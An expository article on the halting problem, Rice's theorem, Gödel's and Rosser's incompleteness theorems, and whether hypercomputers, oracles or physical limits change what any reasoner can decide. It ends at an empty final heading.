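# Undecidability and incompleteness as limits on any reasoner

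## What did Turing, Rice and Gödel prove?

Undecidability and incompleteness are limits on what algorithms can answer and on what axioms can prove. A problem, meaning an infinite family of yes-or-no questions, is undecidable if no single algorithm answers every question in the family correctly. A set of axioms is incomplete if its language contains a statement that the axioms neither prove nor refute. The Austrian logician Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that a very broad class of axiom systems is incomplete and that adding axioms does not make them complete. Five years later Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently gave the first proofs of undecidability, and in 1953 H. G. Rice showed that it affects almost every question about what a computer program computes. None of these proofs depends on a machine's speed or intelligence. People therefore cite the theorems in disputes about the reach of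 human and artificial minds, and many of those disputes depend on exactly what the theorems state.

Work on undecidability began in 1928, when David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann posed the *Entscheidungsproblem* (German for "decision problem"), which asks for a general procedure for determining whether a given formula of formal logic is provable. Mathematicians would have recognised such a procedure if someone had shown them one. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems*, proving that none exists requires a precise mathematical account of what a mechanical procedure is, which nobody had in 1928.

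### Turing machines, problems and instances

Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, defined mechanical calculation by considering a person doing sums on squared paper. The person can distinguish only finitely many symbols, see only a limited patch of paper at a glance, and be in only finitely many relevant states of mind. Turing argued that a single long strip of paper would do just as well. The result is a Turing machine, a finite table of rules operating on an unlimited tape of squares. At each step the machine reads one square, and the symbol there and the machine's current state determine what it does next. It may write or erase a symbol, move one square left or right, and change state. Turing's first example has four states and prints 0, 1, 0, 1 forever.

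Turing then turned each table of rules into a whole number. The machine that prints alternating digits becomes a number 47 digits long. Almost everything else depends on this coding, because a machine written as a number can be the input to another machine. Turing used the coding to design a universal machine, which reads the description of any other machine and imitates it. In modern terms, the description is a program and the universal machine is a computer with unlimited memory.

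The Church–Turing thesis is the claim that a Turing machine can work out anything a person could work out with pencil and paper by following a finite list of exact instructions, without ingenuity. It is not a theorem, because what a person could work out this way is an informal notion, but the evidence for it is strong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* lists half a dozen other attempts to define mechanical calculation, and all of them pick out exactly the same functions, though some look nothing like Turing's. Gödel himself found Church's earlier definition unconvincing and was persuaded only when he saw Turing's. Whether physics permits a machine that can do more than follow such instructions is a separate question.

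A *problem* is a collection of yes-or-no questions, and each question is an *instance* of the problem. For example, "Does this program ever stop?" is a problem with one instance for each pair of program and input, and "Does this particular 40-line program stop on input 7?" is one of those instances. An algorithm decides a problem if it finishes on every instance with the correct yes or no, and a problem is decidable if such an algorithm exists.

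### The halting problem

The halting problem is the problem of telling, for any program p and any input x, whether p eventually stops when someone runs it on x. Suppose, for the sake of argument, that a programmer has written a routine `halts(p, x)` that always finishes and always gives the right answer. Then a few more lines yield a troublesome program:

```
define contrary(p):
    if halts(p, p) is "yes":
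        loop forever
    else:
        stop
```

The routine `contrary` takes a program p and checks whether p would stop when given its own text as input. Programs can take their own text as input; a word counter, for example, can count the words in its own source file. `contrary` then does the opposite of what p would do, looping if p would stop and stopping if p would loop.

When `contrary` runs on its own text, `halts` must return "yes" or "no". If it returns "yes", meaning that `contrary` stops on itself, `contrary` goes into the infinite loop. If it returns "no", `contrary` stops at once. Both answers are wrong, but `halts` was supposed never to be wrong, so no such routine exists and the halting problem is undecidable.

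*Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?* (Hamkins and Nenu, 2024) points out that Turing's 1936 paper does not contain this argument, though textbooks usually credit it to that paper. Turing designed his machines to run for ever, printing the digits of a number, and the paper never uses the word "halt". He proved that no algorithm can determine, for every machine, whether it will ever print a given symbol, such as 0. Stephen Kleene published the self-referential argument about stopping in 1952, and Martin Davis named the halting problem in 1958. Hamkins and Nenu still think it fair to write that Turing "essentially proved" the result, because the printing and halting problems are so nearly the same. Rewriting a program to print a special symbol just before it stops turns a question about halting into one about printing, and making a program stop when it prints the symbol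 does the reverse.

A translation of that kind is called a *reduction*. If every instance of problem A can be mechanically translated into an instance of problem B with the same answer, then an algorithm for B would yield an algorithm for A. So if A is undecidable, B is too. Most undecidability proofs since 1936 reduce the halting problem to the problem in question.

A cautious halting tester never gives a false answer, but it sometimes runs forever without giving one. If we build `contrary` from such a tester, then `contrary` running on itself does the opposite of whatever the tester predicts. Both "yes" and "no" would be false, so the tester never answers, and `contrary` waits for it forever. Anyone who knows that the tester never gives a false answer can therefore work out that `contrary` does not stop. We could add that answer to the tester by hand, but the improved tester would have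 its own, slightly different `contrary` and would fail on that program.

The halting problem is undecidable, but it is *semidecidable*: a procedure can answer "yes" after finitely many steps whenever a program halts, but may run forever when it doesn't. The procedure is simply to run the program and wait for it to stop. Poonen's *Undecidable problems* (2012) describes a way to list every program that halts without getting stuck on the ones that don't. The method works in rounds. The tenth round, for instance, gives programs 1 to 10 ten steps each and lists any that finish in that time. Later rounds take in more programs and allow more steps, so every halting program is eventually listed.

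No program can list all the non-halting programs in the same way. If one could, every program would eventually appear on one of the two lists, so running both side by side would decide the halting problem. The difficulty therefore lies entirely with claims that a given computation runs for ever. Logicians call these Pi-1 statements, though "never-halts statements" is plainer. A false one can be refuted by running the computation until it halts, but a true one may have no direct, finite confirmation of that kind, so someone who wants to know has to find an argument.

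Many famous mathematical claims are equivalent to saying that some program never stops. Goldbach's conjecture, for example, is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. A program can check the even numbers in order, starting from 4, by trying all the pairs of primes below each, and stop at the first one that is not such a sum. The conjecture is true exactly when this program never stops, so a perfect halting tester would have settled it in one call.

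### Rice's theorem

Other questions about programs are also undecidable, such as whether a program outputs 0 on at least one input. Given a program p and an input x, we can write a new program that ignores its own input, runs p on x, and outputs 0 if that run finishes. The new program outputs 0 exactly when p halts on x. An algorithm that could tell whether a program ever outputs 0 would therefore solve the halting problem, so no such algorithm exists.

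Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, proved that the same thing happens across the board. The modern version, which the lecture notes *Rice's Theorem* set out compactly, needs one definition. Two programs are equivalent if they halt on exactly the same inputs and give the same output wherever they halt. Now let S be a set of programs that meets two conditions:

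- some program belongs to S and some program does not;
- whenever two programs are equivalent, either both belong to S or neither does.

Then no algorithm decides, for an arbitrary program, whether it belongs to S.

The first condition excludes properties that all programs have or that none has, which an algorithm can decide by always answering "yes" or always answering "no". The second condition formalizes the requirement that S correspond to a *semantic* property, one that depends on what a program computes and not on its source code or running time.

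The proof is a reduction from halting, and it generalises the trick with 0. Let N be a program that loops for ever on every input, and suppose first that N lies outside S. By the first condition there is some program A inside S. Given any p and x whose halting is in question, write this program, without running it:

```
define B(y):
    run p on x, ignoring its output
    return A(y)
```

If p halts on x, then B gets past its first line and behaves as A does, so B is equivalent to A and belongs to S. If p runs forever on x, then B never gets past its first line on any input, so B is equivalent to N and lies outside S. An algorithm for membership in S, applied to the text of B, would therefore determine whether p halts on x, which no algorithm can do in general. If N is in S, the same argument works with the set of programs outside S in place of S, since any algorithm that decides membership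 also decides non-membership.

Rice's theorem covers properties such as "never outputs 0" and "computes the same function as this given program", however simple the given program is. For example, no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program is equivalent to the single line `return 0`. A compiler that always found the shortest equivalent of its input would need to recognise such programs, so no such compiler exists.

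Rice's theorem does not cover "has fewer than 100 lines", because two equivalent programs can differ in length. Counting the lines decides that property. The theorem also does not cover "halts on input 7 within 1,000 steps", because equivalent programs can run at different speeds. Running the program for 1,000 steps decides that one. But a property outside Rice's theorem can still be undecidable. "Ever reaches line 50" is an example. It depends on the program's text and execution rather than the function computed, and replacing every stopping point in a program with a jump to line 50 turns the question into the halting problem.

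Rice's own version concerned programs that list sets of numbers. He concluded that no general method can extract any information about the set from the program. He then showed that this holds even if the method only has to handle programs that halt on every input, or a narrower class whose loops all have limits fixed before they start. He also added a qualification that later discussions often drop: "Of course there will exist special methods for particular functions." The theorem concerns a method that works for every program. It doesn't prevent a programmer from proving that a particular sorting routine sorts correctly, which is often possible.

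### From halting to Gödel's first theorem

Gödel's theorems are about proofs, and they connect to programs through the requirement that a machine be able to check those proofs. A *formal theory* is a set of axioms and rules of inference for which a program can tell whether any given text is a correct proof. A program can then list all the theorems by going through every possible text in order of length and recording what each correct proof proves. The standard examples are Peano arithmetic (PA), the usual axioms for the whole numbers, and ZFC, the axioms of set theory on which most of mathematics rests. A theory is *consistent* if it never proves both a statement and its negation. It is *sound* if everything it proves is true. Every sound theory is consistent, but a consistent theory can still prove false statements.

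Statements about programs can be translated into statements about whole numbers. According to the course handout *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorem via Undecidability of the Halting Problem*, for any Turing machine and any input there is a formula that some whole number satisfies exactly when the machine accepts the input. The formula uses only addition, multiplication, comparison and the ordinary logical symbols, and the number encodes a record of the successful run. So a theory of arithmetic has a sentence for "p halts on x" and another for "p never halts on x", even if whoever wrote the axioms didn't have computers in mind.

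Suppose now that some theory T is sound and settles every such sentence. Then the following routine would work:

```
define halts(p, x):
    go through the proofs of T in order of length:
        if one proves "p halts on x", return "yes"
        if one proves "p never halts on x", return "no"
```

The search always ends because T settles every case, and its answer is true because T is sound. The search would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible. So no sound formal theory settles every halting question, and this is already a version of Gödel's first incompleteness theorem. Scott Aaronson, in *Rosser’s Theorem via Turing machines*, prefers to teach it this way because a student who can program finds it obvious that a machine can list the theorems and doesn't need to work through Gödel's coding of formulas.

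If a sound theory that includes basic arithmetic cannot settle whether a program p halts on an input x, then p runs for ever on x. If p did halt, the run would be finite, and writing it out with a check of each step would amount to a proof that p halts. Hamkins and Nenu use this fact to restate Turing's answer to Hilbert: a program prints 0 if and only if PA proves that it does, so an algorithm that could recognise the theorems of PA would solve the printing problem. For every sound theory that includes basic arithmetic, there is a program that runs for ever on some input although the theory does not prove that it does. Poonen adds that there must be infinitely many such cases. If there were only finitely many, an algorithm could store the right answers to them in a table, use the theory for everything else, and so solve the halting problem.

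### The Gödel sentence

It is possible to write down one such program explicitly. Fix a theory T and consider:

```
define seeker(p):
    search the proofs of T for a proof of "p never halts on p"
    if the search finds one, stop
```

When `seeker` runs on its own text, it searches for a proof in T that this run never ends, and it stops if it finds one. Let G be the sentence "seeker never halts on seeker". The run ends exactly when T proves G, so G is true exactly when T does not prove it.

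That is the defining feature of a *Gödel sentence* for T. If T proved G, the search would succeed and the run would stop. T can verify any finite run, so it would also prove that the run stops, which contradicts G. So if T is consistent, it does not prove G, and G is therefore true. If T is sound, it does not prove the negation of G either, since the negation is false. G is then *independent* of T, meaning T neither proves nor refutes it.

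Gödel had no Turing machines in 1931, and he constructed his sentence using arithmetic alone. He assigned a number to every formula and every proof, which turned "text a is a proof of formula b" into a relation between two whole numbers that a theory with basic arithmetic can check case by case. From this relation he formed an arithmetical expression for "provable in T". He then constructed a sentence G such that T proves that G is equivalent to "G is not provable in T". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on Gödel's theorems cautions against taking too literally the common description of G as a sentence about itself. T proves only that the two sides of the equivalence have the same truth value, which is weaker than proving that they mean the same thing but is enough for the proof of the theorem.

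Gödel first proved the theorem for a version of the system in Whitehead and Russell's *Principia Mathematica*. He could extend it to every consistent formal theory with a modest amount of arithmetic only after Turing had made the notion of a formal theory exact, and he credited Turing for this. Robinson arithmetic is enough, though it has only seven axioms, which govern zero, successor, addition and multiplication, and no principle of induction.

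Some theories fall below that threshold. The theory of whole numbers with addition alone is complete and decidable. Alfred Tarski proved the same of the elementary theory of the real numbers with both addition and multiplication, and of elementary Euclidean geometry. The real numbers are easier than the whole numbers here because their elementary theory cannot single out the whole numbers, and so cannot describe programs. At the other extreme, the set of *all* true sentences of arithmetic is complete and consistent. The theorem does not apply to it because no program can list it, and for the same reason nobody can use it as a set of axioms.

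### Rosser's improvement and the second theorem

To show that T does not prove G, we assumed only that T is consistent. To show that T does not refute G, we assumed that T is sound. Consistency is not enough for the second result, because a consistent theory can falsely prove that `seeker` stops. Such a theory would prove, for each number n, that the run has not ended after n steps, and would also prove that the run ends at some point. The last claim is false, but no finite set of the theory's theorems is contradictory. Gödel excluded such theories by assuming a technical condition somewhat stronger than consistency.

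J. Barkley Rosser removed that assumption in 1936 by using a different sentence, R, which in Aaronson's paraphrase amounts to "for every proof of this sentence in T, there is a shorter disproof." Suppose T proves R. Only finitely many texts are shorter than that proof, so one can check whether any of them disproves R. If one does, T is inconsistent. If none does, T can prove this by the same finite check and conclude that R is false, so T is still inconsistent. Now suppose T disproves R. One can check all texts up to the length of that disproof for a proof of R. If there is one, T is inconsistent. If there is none, any proof of R must be longer than the disproof, as R requires. T can prove this too, so it proves R and is again inconsistent. A consistent theory therefore neither proves nor disproves R. Rosser's change gives the first incompleteness theorem its usual form, which is that every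 consistent formal theory that includes basic arithmetic leaves some arithmetical sentence undecided.

Aaronson found a way to derive this stronger theorem from programs as well, and later learned that Kleene had published much the same argument in 1967. It uses an easier variant of the halting problem. A "consistent guesser" receives a program that may output yes, output no, or run for ever. It must always guess yes or no, even if the program runs for ever, and its guess must match the program's output if there is one. No such guesser can exist, because one could write a program that runs the guesser on the program's own code and then outputs the opposite. A consistent theory that settled every sentence would supply a guesser, since one could search for a proof or disproof of "this program outputs yes" and go with whichever came first. The theory need not be sound, because when a program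 does produce an output, a consistent theory cannot prove the wrong answer.

Gödel's second theorem is that a consistent theory T with enough arithmetic does not prove the sentence "T is consistent". This sentence too can be translated into arithmetic, because it is a claim about which proofs exist. It is also a never-halts statement, because it is true exactly when a program that searches the theorems of T for a contradiction runs forever.

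The `seeker` program shows why, and the web note *Godel second incompleteness theorem by Turing machines* contains a short proof along these lines. The reasoning above established that *if T is consistent, then `seeker` never halts on itself*. That reasoning is elementary and can be formalized in T. If T could also prove its own consistency, it would therefore prove that `seeker` never halts on itself, which is the sentence G. The search for a proof of G would then succeed, so `seeker` would halt and T would be inconsistent. Hence if T is consistent, it does not prove its own consistency.

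A full proof takes more work than this sketch suggests. T needs more arithmetic than the first theorem requires, because it has to formalise the whole argument, and the first detailed proof appeared only in 1939, in a book by Hilbert and Paul Bernays. The theorem also depends on which sentence is used to express consistency. If "provable" is defined in the roundabout way that Rosser devised for his own proof, T can prove the resulting statement of "consistency", although the roundabout and ordinary definitions apply to exactly the same formulas whenever T is consistent. The theorem holds for sentences that express consistency in a natural way, and logicians have had to work to make "natural" precise.

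The second theorem also shows that a theory can be consistent but unsound. One example is PA with the added axiom "PA is inconsistent". If PA is consistent, it does not prove its own consistency, so adding this axiom creates no contradiction. The enlarged theory is then consistent, but it proves a false statement. Aaronson calls such theories "self-hating".

ZFC can still prove that PA is consistent, but if ZFC is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency.

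### The order of the quantifiers

Turing's theorem has the form *for every algorithm, there is an instance that it fails to answer correctly*. The order matters, because no single instance makes every algorithm fail. As Poonen points out, for any single yes-or-no question, either the program that prints "yes" or the program that prints "no" is correct, even if nobody knows which. So a single question cannot be undecidable in Turing's sense; only an infinite family of questions can. Turing's theorem therefore rules out arguments that need one method for all programs, but not arguments that need an answer about only one program, though that answer may still be very hard to find.

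Incompleteness follows the same pattern. Every consistent formal theory T that includes basic arithmetic has a sentence it can neither prove nor refute, but no sentence is undecided in all such theories, because adding a sentence that T leaves undecided to T as an axiom gives a consistent theory that proves it. Adding an axiom doesn't provide a reason to believe it, but for T's Gödel sentence G there often is one. Gödel's argument gives anyone who is confident that T is consistent equally good grounds for accepting G. The theory formed by adding G has its own Gödel sentence, and no consistent formal extension of T is complete.

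The limit is not trivial, even though it is relative to a formal system. ZFC is more than strong enough for ordinary mathematics, but by the first theorem, if it is consistent, there are truths of arithmetic that it does not prove. To prove one of them, a mathematician would need a principle beyond those that colleagues now accept without argument, and would have to persuade them of it.

Popular accounts often omit that unprovability is relative to a theory, usually in the headline. Bischoff (2026), in *How the mathematician Gödel proved that not everything can be proven*, uses the heading "Why some mathematical theorems will always be unprovable", although the text below it makes the claim depend on keeping the present foundations. Quanta Magazine's *How Gödel's Proof Works* (2020) calls both the continuum hypothesis and the halting problem "undecidable" questions. The continuum hypothesis,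 which concerns the sizes of infinite sets, is a single statement that is independent of a particular theory, ZFC, if ZFC is consistent. The halting problem is an infinite family of questions, and no single algorithm can answer them all. The literature uses "undecidable" in both senses, but here it is clearer to use it only for problems and to call statements "independent".

In 1936, Turing defined a sequence of digits in which the nth digit records whether the number n describes a machine that goes on printing figures forever, and he proved that no machine computes the sequence. He added that, as far as anyone knew, it might be possible to calculate any given number of its digits, "but not by a uniform process". After enough digits, he wrote, the calculator would need an essentially new method to get more.

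## Do the limits bind every possible reasoner?

Turing's theorem concerns Turing machines, which he modelled on a person calculating with pencil and paper. Applying it to brains, AI systems or anything else that reasons requires the further premise that no physical process can compute what a Turing machine cannot, known as the physical Church–Turing thesis. *Computing over the Reals* illustrates the difference with polynomial equations. No Turing machine can tell, for every such equation, whether it has a solution in whole numbers, but concluding that no device of any kind will ever do so requires the physical thesis.

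The physical thesis differs from the Church–Turing thesis proper, which concerns only what a person could work out by following exact instructions. Evidence for one does not automatically support the other. The early definitions of mechanical calculation agree, but all of them were attempts to capture what a human clerk can do, so their agreement leaves open what other physical systems can do. People often cite this agreement as proof that no machine could do more, an error the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the "equivalence fallacy".

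### The physical Church–Turing thesis

If the thesis covers every physical process, it is probably false. Suppose someone watches a lump of radioactive material and writes 1 for each second in which an atom decays and 0 for every other second. If decay is truly random, as quantum mechanics implies, then with probability one no Turing machine prints the resulting infinite string, because one can list all the Turing machines but no list contains every infinite string of digits.

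The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* therefore distinguishes a "bold" thesis about all physical processes from a "modest" one about processes that someone could use to compute. For a process to count as usable, the user must be able to choose the input, read the output and repeat the run, and a rule fixed in advance must determine which output is correct. The device must also be possible to build and must not break down before it finishes. The radioactive lump is not a computer in this sense, because nobody can set it to answer a chosen question. Arguments about reasoners need only the modest thesis, since a user could put questions to any reasoner that answers them.

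The thesis rules out certain patterns as well as certain computers. *Bounds on the rates of growth and convergence of all physical processes* (Ord, 2024) describes a row of squares, all black except that the square at position 2ⁿ × 3ᵐ is white exactly when the nth Turing machine halts on the mth input. Anyone who could inspect the row could look up the answer to any halting question. If the thesis is true, nobody can make such a row, or a lamp that flashes in the same pattern.

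The evidence for the thesis comes from engineering and physics. Every computer that anyone has built computes only what Turing machines can compute, and physicists simulate many kinds of physical systems on them. *Physically-Relativized Church-Turing Hypotheses* (2008) mentions a suggestion that physics should adopt the thesis as an axiom, much as repeated failures to build a perpetual motion machine led to the second law of thermodynamics.

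The logician Robin Gandy offered a more theoretical argument in 1980. He considered machines made of discrete parts and assumed that the parts come in finitely many kinds, that none is smaller than a certain size, and that no signal travels faster than a certain speed. Each part's next state then depends only on its immediate surroundings. A Turing machine can therefore work out the next state of the whole machine by updating the parts one at a time, even if they all change at once in the real machine. Gandy's argument does not cover machines whose parts vary continuously. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it also leaves out some discrete designs, including computers that exploit the distortion of time near a black hole.

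Nobody can prove the physical thesis by mathematics alone, because it is true under some laws of physics and false under others. Gandy noted that it fails in a Newtonian world where messengers can travel at any speed. In 2008 Nachum Dershowitz and Yuri Gurevich derived the classical Church–Turing thesis from a set of axioms. The mathematician Peter Shor objected that the axioms cover neither probabilistic nor quantum computation and so are false of the real world. *Basic interactive algorithms* (2025) replies that Shor had the physical thesis in mind, while the derivation establishes only the classical one.

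In his earlier *Hypercomputation*, Ord complained that scientists had accepted a very important physical claim on very weak evidence. He argued that the failure of clever people to design a stronger machine shows at most that the task is difficult. That is a fair point about failed designs, but successful simulations are better evidence for the thesis, because they show that the consequences of the known laws can usually be computed. There are theoretical exceptions. Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards showed in 1981 that the standard equation for waves in three dimensions can lead from computable starting conditions to uncomputable behaviour, though nobody knows whether those starting conditions are physically possible. The thesis is also false if the physicist Roger Penrose is right that brains use non-computable physics. In 2024 Ord still called the thesis unproven, but he conjectured that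 the limits it implies hold in our universe.

### Speed, chance, quantum computing and learning

The proof that the halting problem is undecidable doesn't depend on how fast the tester runs. The program `contrary` waits for the tester's answer, however quickly it comes, and then does the opposite. Parallel processors don't help, because a single processor can simulate a million of them by taking one step for each in turn.

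Randomness doesn't remove these limits, because an ordinary program can simulate every possible sequence of coin flips. Suppose a coin-flipping program answers each instance of some yes-or-no problem correctly with probability at least 2/3. The ordinary program follows all the possible sequences of flips, one step further each round, and keeps running totals of the probability of those that have ended in "yes" and those that have ended in "no". The total for the correct answer must eventually pass 1/2, and the total for the wrong answer can never exceed 1/3. So the program waits until one total passes 1/2 and gives that answer, which is always right. Since no ordinary program can solve the halting problem, no coin-flipping program can solve it in this sense either.

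A random-looking device would help only if its outputs were correlated with the right answers. Ord points out that a device able to predict any digit of a suitable uncomputable number with 51% accuracy would be a usable hypercomputer, a machine that computes more than a Turing machine can. If its errors were independent between runs, a user could run it many times for each digit and take the majority answer.

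Describing the state of a quantum computer with n qubits takes up to 2ⁿ numbers, called amplitudes. Each operation changes the amplitudes by a known rule. An ordinary computer can store the whole list, apply the rule to any desired accuracy, and calculate the probability of each result. This simulation always finishes, though it is exponentially slow because each additional qubit doubles the list. Quantum computers can therefore be much faster at some tasks, but they can't compute anything that an ordinary computer can't. Aaronson, Bavarian and Gueltrini write in *Computability Theory of Closed Timelike Curves* (2016) that computability is "serenely insensitive" to whether a machine is deterministic, randomised or quantum.

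Learning systems change with experience, but they follow a rule. In an artificial neural network, for example, a training procedure adjusts numerical connection strengths, called weights, to fit a set of examples. The procedure, the starting weights and the examples together make up one larger program, and `contrary` can call that program like any other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that the kinds of network with current or foreseeable uses are no more powerful than finite-memory machines if they have finitely many units, and are equivalent to Turing machines if they have unlimited memory.

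Interaction with the world can give a program information it did not start with. If that information comes from a computable process, one program can simulate the learner and its surroundings together, so the limit still applies. If it doesn't, a few bits can answer many halting questions. Suppose a reliable informant reveals how many of 1,000 programs eventually halt, a number that fits into 10 bits. One can then run all the programs side by side until that many have stopped, and conclude that the rest never will. Ord uses this method to show that the answers to n halting questions can be recovered from about log n bits. But each hint covers a finite batch of programs, and an informant who could supply the right hint for every batch would be doing something no Turing machine can do. Interaction therefore gets around the limit only if the physical thesis is false.

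### Proposals for hypercomputers

One proposed hypercomputer is an accelerating machine. It completes its first step in one second and each later step in half the time of the one before, so it completes infinitely many steps within two seconds. To test whether a program halts, it writes 0 on a reserved square, simulates the program, and changes the 0 to 1 if the program stops. After two seconds, the square contains the correct answer.

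Newtonian mechanics seems to allow something similar, a machine that builds a smaller and faster copy of itself, which then does the same. E. B. Davies, who described this design in 2001, pointed out that the atomic and quantum nature of matter makes it impossible in our universe. A machine whose first step took one second would have to complete its 145th within the Planck time, about 5 × 10⁻⁴⁴ seconds, and physicists do not expect their present theories to hold at that scale.

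Another proposal is a neural network with infinitely precise weights. A single real number can encode the answers to every halting question, since its nth binary digit can be 1 if the nth program halts and 0 if it doesn't. A network that could read any digit of such a weight would solve the halting problem. This would require physical quantities that stay exact, because noise of any fixed size obscures all but finitely many digits. Whoever built the network would also need to know the halting answers to set the weight. Tien Kieu's quantum design, intended to decide whether polynomial equations have whole-number solutions, also needs infinite precision, and Kieu gave no workable test for when the system has reached the state that encodes the answer.

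According to *Martin Davis* (2025), an overview of the logician's work, Davis argued that such schemes go beyond Turing machines only by violating finiteness conditions essential to Turing's analysis, but he did not rule out some new development in physics.

Under general relativity, an observer could learn the outcome of an infinite computation without a faster computer, because different amounts of time can pass on different paths through spacetime. In a Malament–Hogarth spacetime, a computer can travel forever by its own clock, while an observer on another path takes only a finite time to reach a point where the computer's entire journey lies in the past. The computer simulates a program and sends the observer a signal if the program halts. If no signal has arrived by the time the observer reaches that point, the program never halts.

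Etesi and Németi, in *Non-Turing computations via Malament-Hogarth space-times*, proposed using a rotating black hole to compute what a Turing machine cannot. The computer stays outside and runs forever, while the observer falls in and reaches the inner horizon in finite time. They argued that the observer could survive and use the method to find out whether ZFC is consistent.

Quantum effects appear to block this plan. Borsten and Kim (2026), in *Limits to Computational Acceleration Imposed by Quantum Field Theory and Quantum Gravity*, point out that black holes evaporate by emitting radiation. Surrounding a black hole with radiation at the same temperature could prevent this, but the computer would be exposed to that radiation, and over an infinite time a particle energetic enough to destroy it would almost certainly hit it. A proposed principle of quantum gravity also implies that an observer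 who tries to cross the inner horizon burns up. In anti-de Sitter space, a curved spacetime that also has the Malament–Hogarth property, radiation again destroys the computer.

Borsten and Kim also calculate how much time an observer can gain in ordinary flat spacetime. An accelerating observer ages less than a computer that coasts between the same start and finish, but acceleration also makes empty space seem hot. Let α be the computer's elapsed time divided by the observer's elapsed time τ, and let T be the highest temperature the observer can survive. In units where the speed of light and the basic constants of quantum and thermal physics equal 1,

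ln α ≤ πTτ.

For an observer who can survive 300 kelvin, the limit allows a speed-up by a factor of e to the power of about 10¹⁴ in one second. This is enormous but finite, and no finite speed-up solves the halting problem. The argument about black holes is less secure than this calculation because it relies on unproved conjectures about quantum gravity. Borsten and Kim also exclude observers made purely of information, who could travel at the speed of light and experience no elapsed time.

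Time travel would also be enough. A closed timelike curve is a path through spacetime that leads back into its own past. Aaronson and colleagues use a rule due to the physicist David Deutsch, who avoided paradoxes by requiring that the probabilities of the possible states be the same after a trip around the loop as before it. To find out whether a program P halts, a computer sends a record of P's run around the loop and processes it as follows:

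- if the record correctly shows P halting, leave it alone;
- if the record is correct so far but P has not halted, flip a coin, and either add one more step or go back to the starting record;
- if the record contains a mistake, replace it with the starting record.

If P halts, the only distribution that stays the same puts all the probability on the complete record of its run. If P never halts, the only such distribution gives the starting record probability 1/2, the one-step record 1/4, the two-step record 1/8, and so on. Looking at the record therefore reveals at once whether P halts.

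This works only if closed timelike curves exist, and creating them seems to require exotic conditions such as negative energy density. The curves must also be able to carry records of unlimited length, and Deutsch's rule must not be satisfied in some useless way, such as by the computer never turning on. A loop of fixed size can speed up some computations but cannot solve an undecidable problem.

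The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that nobody has shown that any of the proposed hypercomputers it reviews can be built and would be reliable. A hypercomputer would also be hard to check, because running a program cannot confirm that it never halts. For most "never halts" answers, the user would have to trust the physical theory behind the device.

### The halting problem for machines with an oracle

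Suppose a hypercomputer exists anyway. In 1939 Turing considered machines with an *oracle*, an imagined device that answers every instance of an undecidable problem. Let us add to a programming language an instruction `oracle(p, x)` that correctly returns whether any ordinary program p halts on x. Programs in the enlarged language can solve the original halting problem in one step. But these programs can also halt or run forever, and the oracle answers questions only about ordinary programs, not about programs that call it.

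Suppose a program `halts2`, which may consult the oracle, correctly decides whether any given program in the enlarged language halts. Building `contrary` from `halts2` instead of `halts` gives another program in the enlarged language, and `halts2` is wrong about what that program does when it runs on its own text. So no such `halts2` exists.

A stronger oracle could solve the halting problem for programs that use the first oracle. But by the same argument, programs that use the stronger oracle cannot solve their own halting problem, and this hierarchy of oracles has no end.

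Some familiar mathematical claims, such as the claim that there are infinitely many twin primes, correspond to questions above the lowest level of this hierarchy. Twin primes are pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. A program with the first oracle can test the claim by taking N = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and asking the oracle each time whether a search for a twin pair above N would ever halt. The program stops at the first "no", so it runs forever exactly when there are infinitely many twin primes. The second oracle could determine in one step whether the program ever stops.

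The same search through proofs extends Gödel's first theorem to the hierarchy. If a machine with a given oracle can check the proofs of a sound theory, that theory does not settle every halting question about programs with that oracle.

The argument requires only a larger machine of the same kind that can consult the reasoner and then do the opposite of what it predicts. If the physical Church–Turing thesis is false, some reasoners could answer questions that no Turing machine can, but they still could not solve the halting problem for machines of their own kind. Aaronson and colleagues proved that computers with Deutsch's closed timelike curves can decide exactly what ordinary programs can decide with a halting oracle. Such computers therefore could not solve the halting problem for programs that use that oracle.

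### Machines with finite memory

Real computers, unlike Turing machines, have limited memory. A machine with n bits of memory, counting everything that can affect its next step, has at most 2ⁿ possible states. If it follows fixed rules and receives no outside input, each state determines the next. Within 2ⁿ steps it must therefore either halt or return to an earlier state. If it returns, it repeats the same cycle for ever.

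The halting problem is decidable for machines with finite memory. A somewhat larger computer can run two copies of such a machine, one twice as fast as the other. Either the faster copy halts, or the two copies eventually reach the same state at the same time, which shows that the machine is in a loop.

Borsten and Kim discuss the Bekenstein bound, according to which a physical computer with limited size and energy can have only finitely many different memory states. If the bound holds, Turing's theorem, taken literally, does not show that halting is undecidable for such computers.

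The difficulty is the time required. A machine with n = 300 bits of memory, about enough to store a short sentence, has 2³⁰⁰ possible states, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms, so the machine has about 20 billion states for every atom. At a billion steps per second, going through them all would take about 5 × 10⁶³ times the present age of the universe. The number of states is far larger for a laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory, which has more than 10¹¹ bits.

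The diagonal argument also has a finite version. Suppose a halting tester runs in n bits of memory. A program that calls the tester and does the opposite needs only slightly more memory, so the tester cannot be right about every program of that size. A perfect tester for all programs up to a given size therefore needs more memory than that size, give or take a small fixed amount.

### Being right in the end

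A reasoner can also do better on the halting problem if it may change its answer. It guesses "runs for ever", runs the program, and switches its guess to "halts" if the program stops. It changes its guess at most once, and for every program the guess is eventually correct and stays correct. But while the program is still running, the reasoner can't tell from this procedure whether its current guess is final.

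Ord describes the same procedure for all programs at once. It writes a 0 for every program, takes turns running them, and changes the nth digit to 1 when the nth program halts. Every digit eventually takes its correct value, but no algorithm can determine in general which of the remaining 0s are permanent.

In separate papers in 1965, Hilary Putnam and E. Mark Gold studied what is now called limit computation, in which a method may change its answer any finite number of times on each instance, as long as it finally settles on the right one. These methods can solve exactly the problems that a program with a halting oracle can decide. An ordinary computer can therefore match such a program if nobody needs to know when its answers are final. Some problems are still beyond these methods, such as determining whether any given program halts on every possible input.

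No algorithm can calculate from a program's text how long to wait before the guess about whether it halts is certain to be final. If one could, we could solve the halting problem by running the program for that long and reading off the guess.

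## How small can an unanswerable question be?

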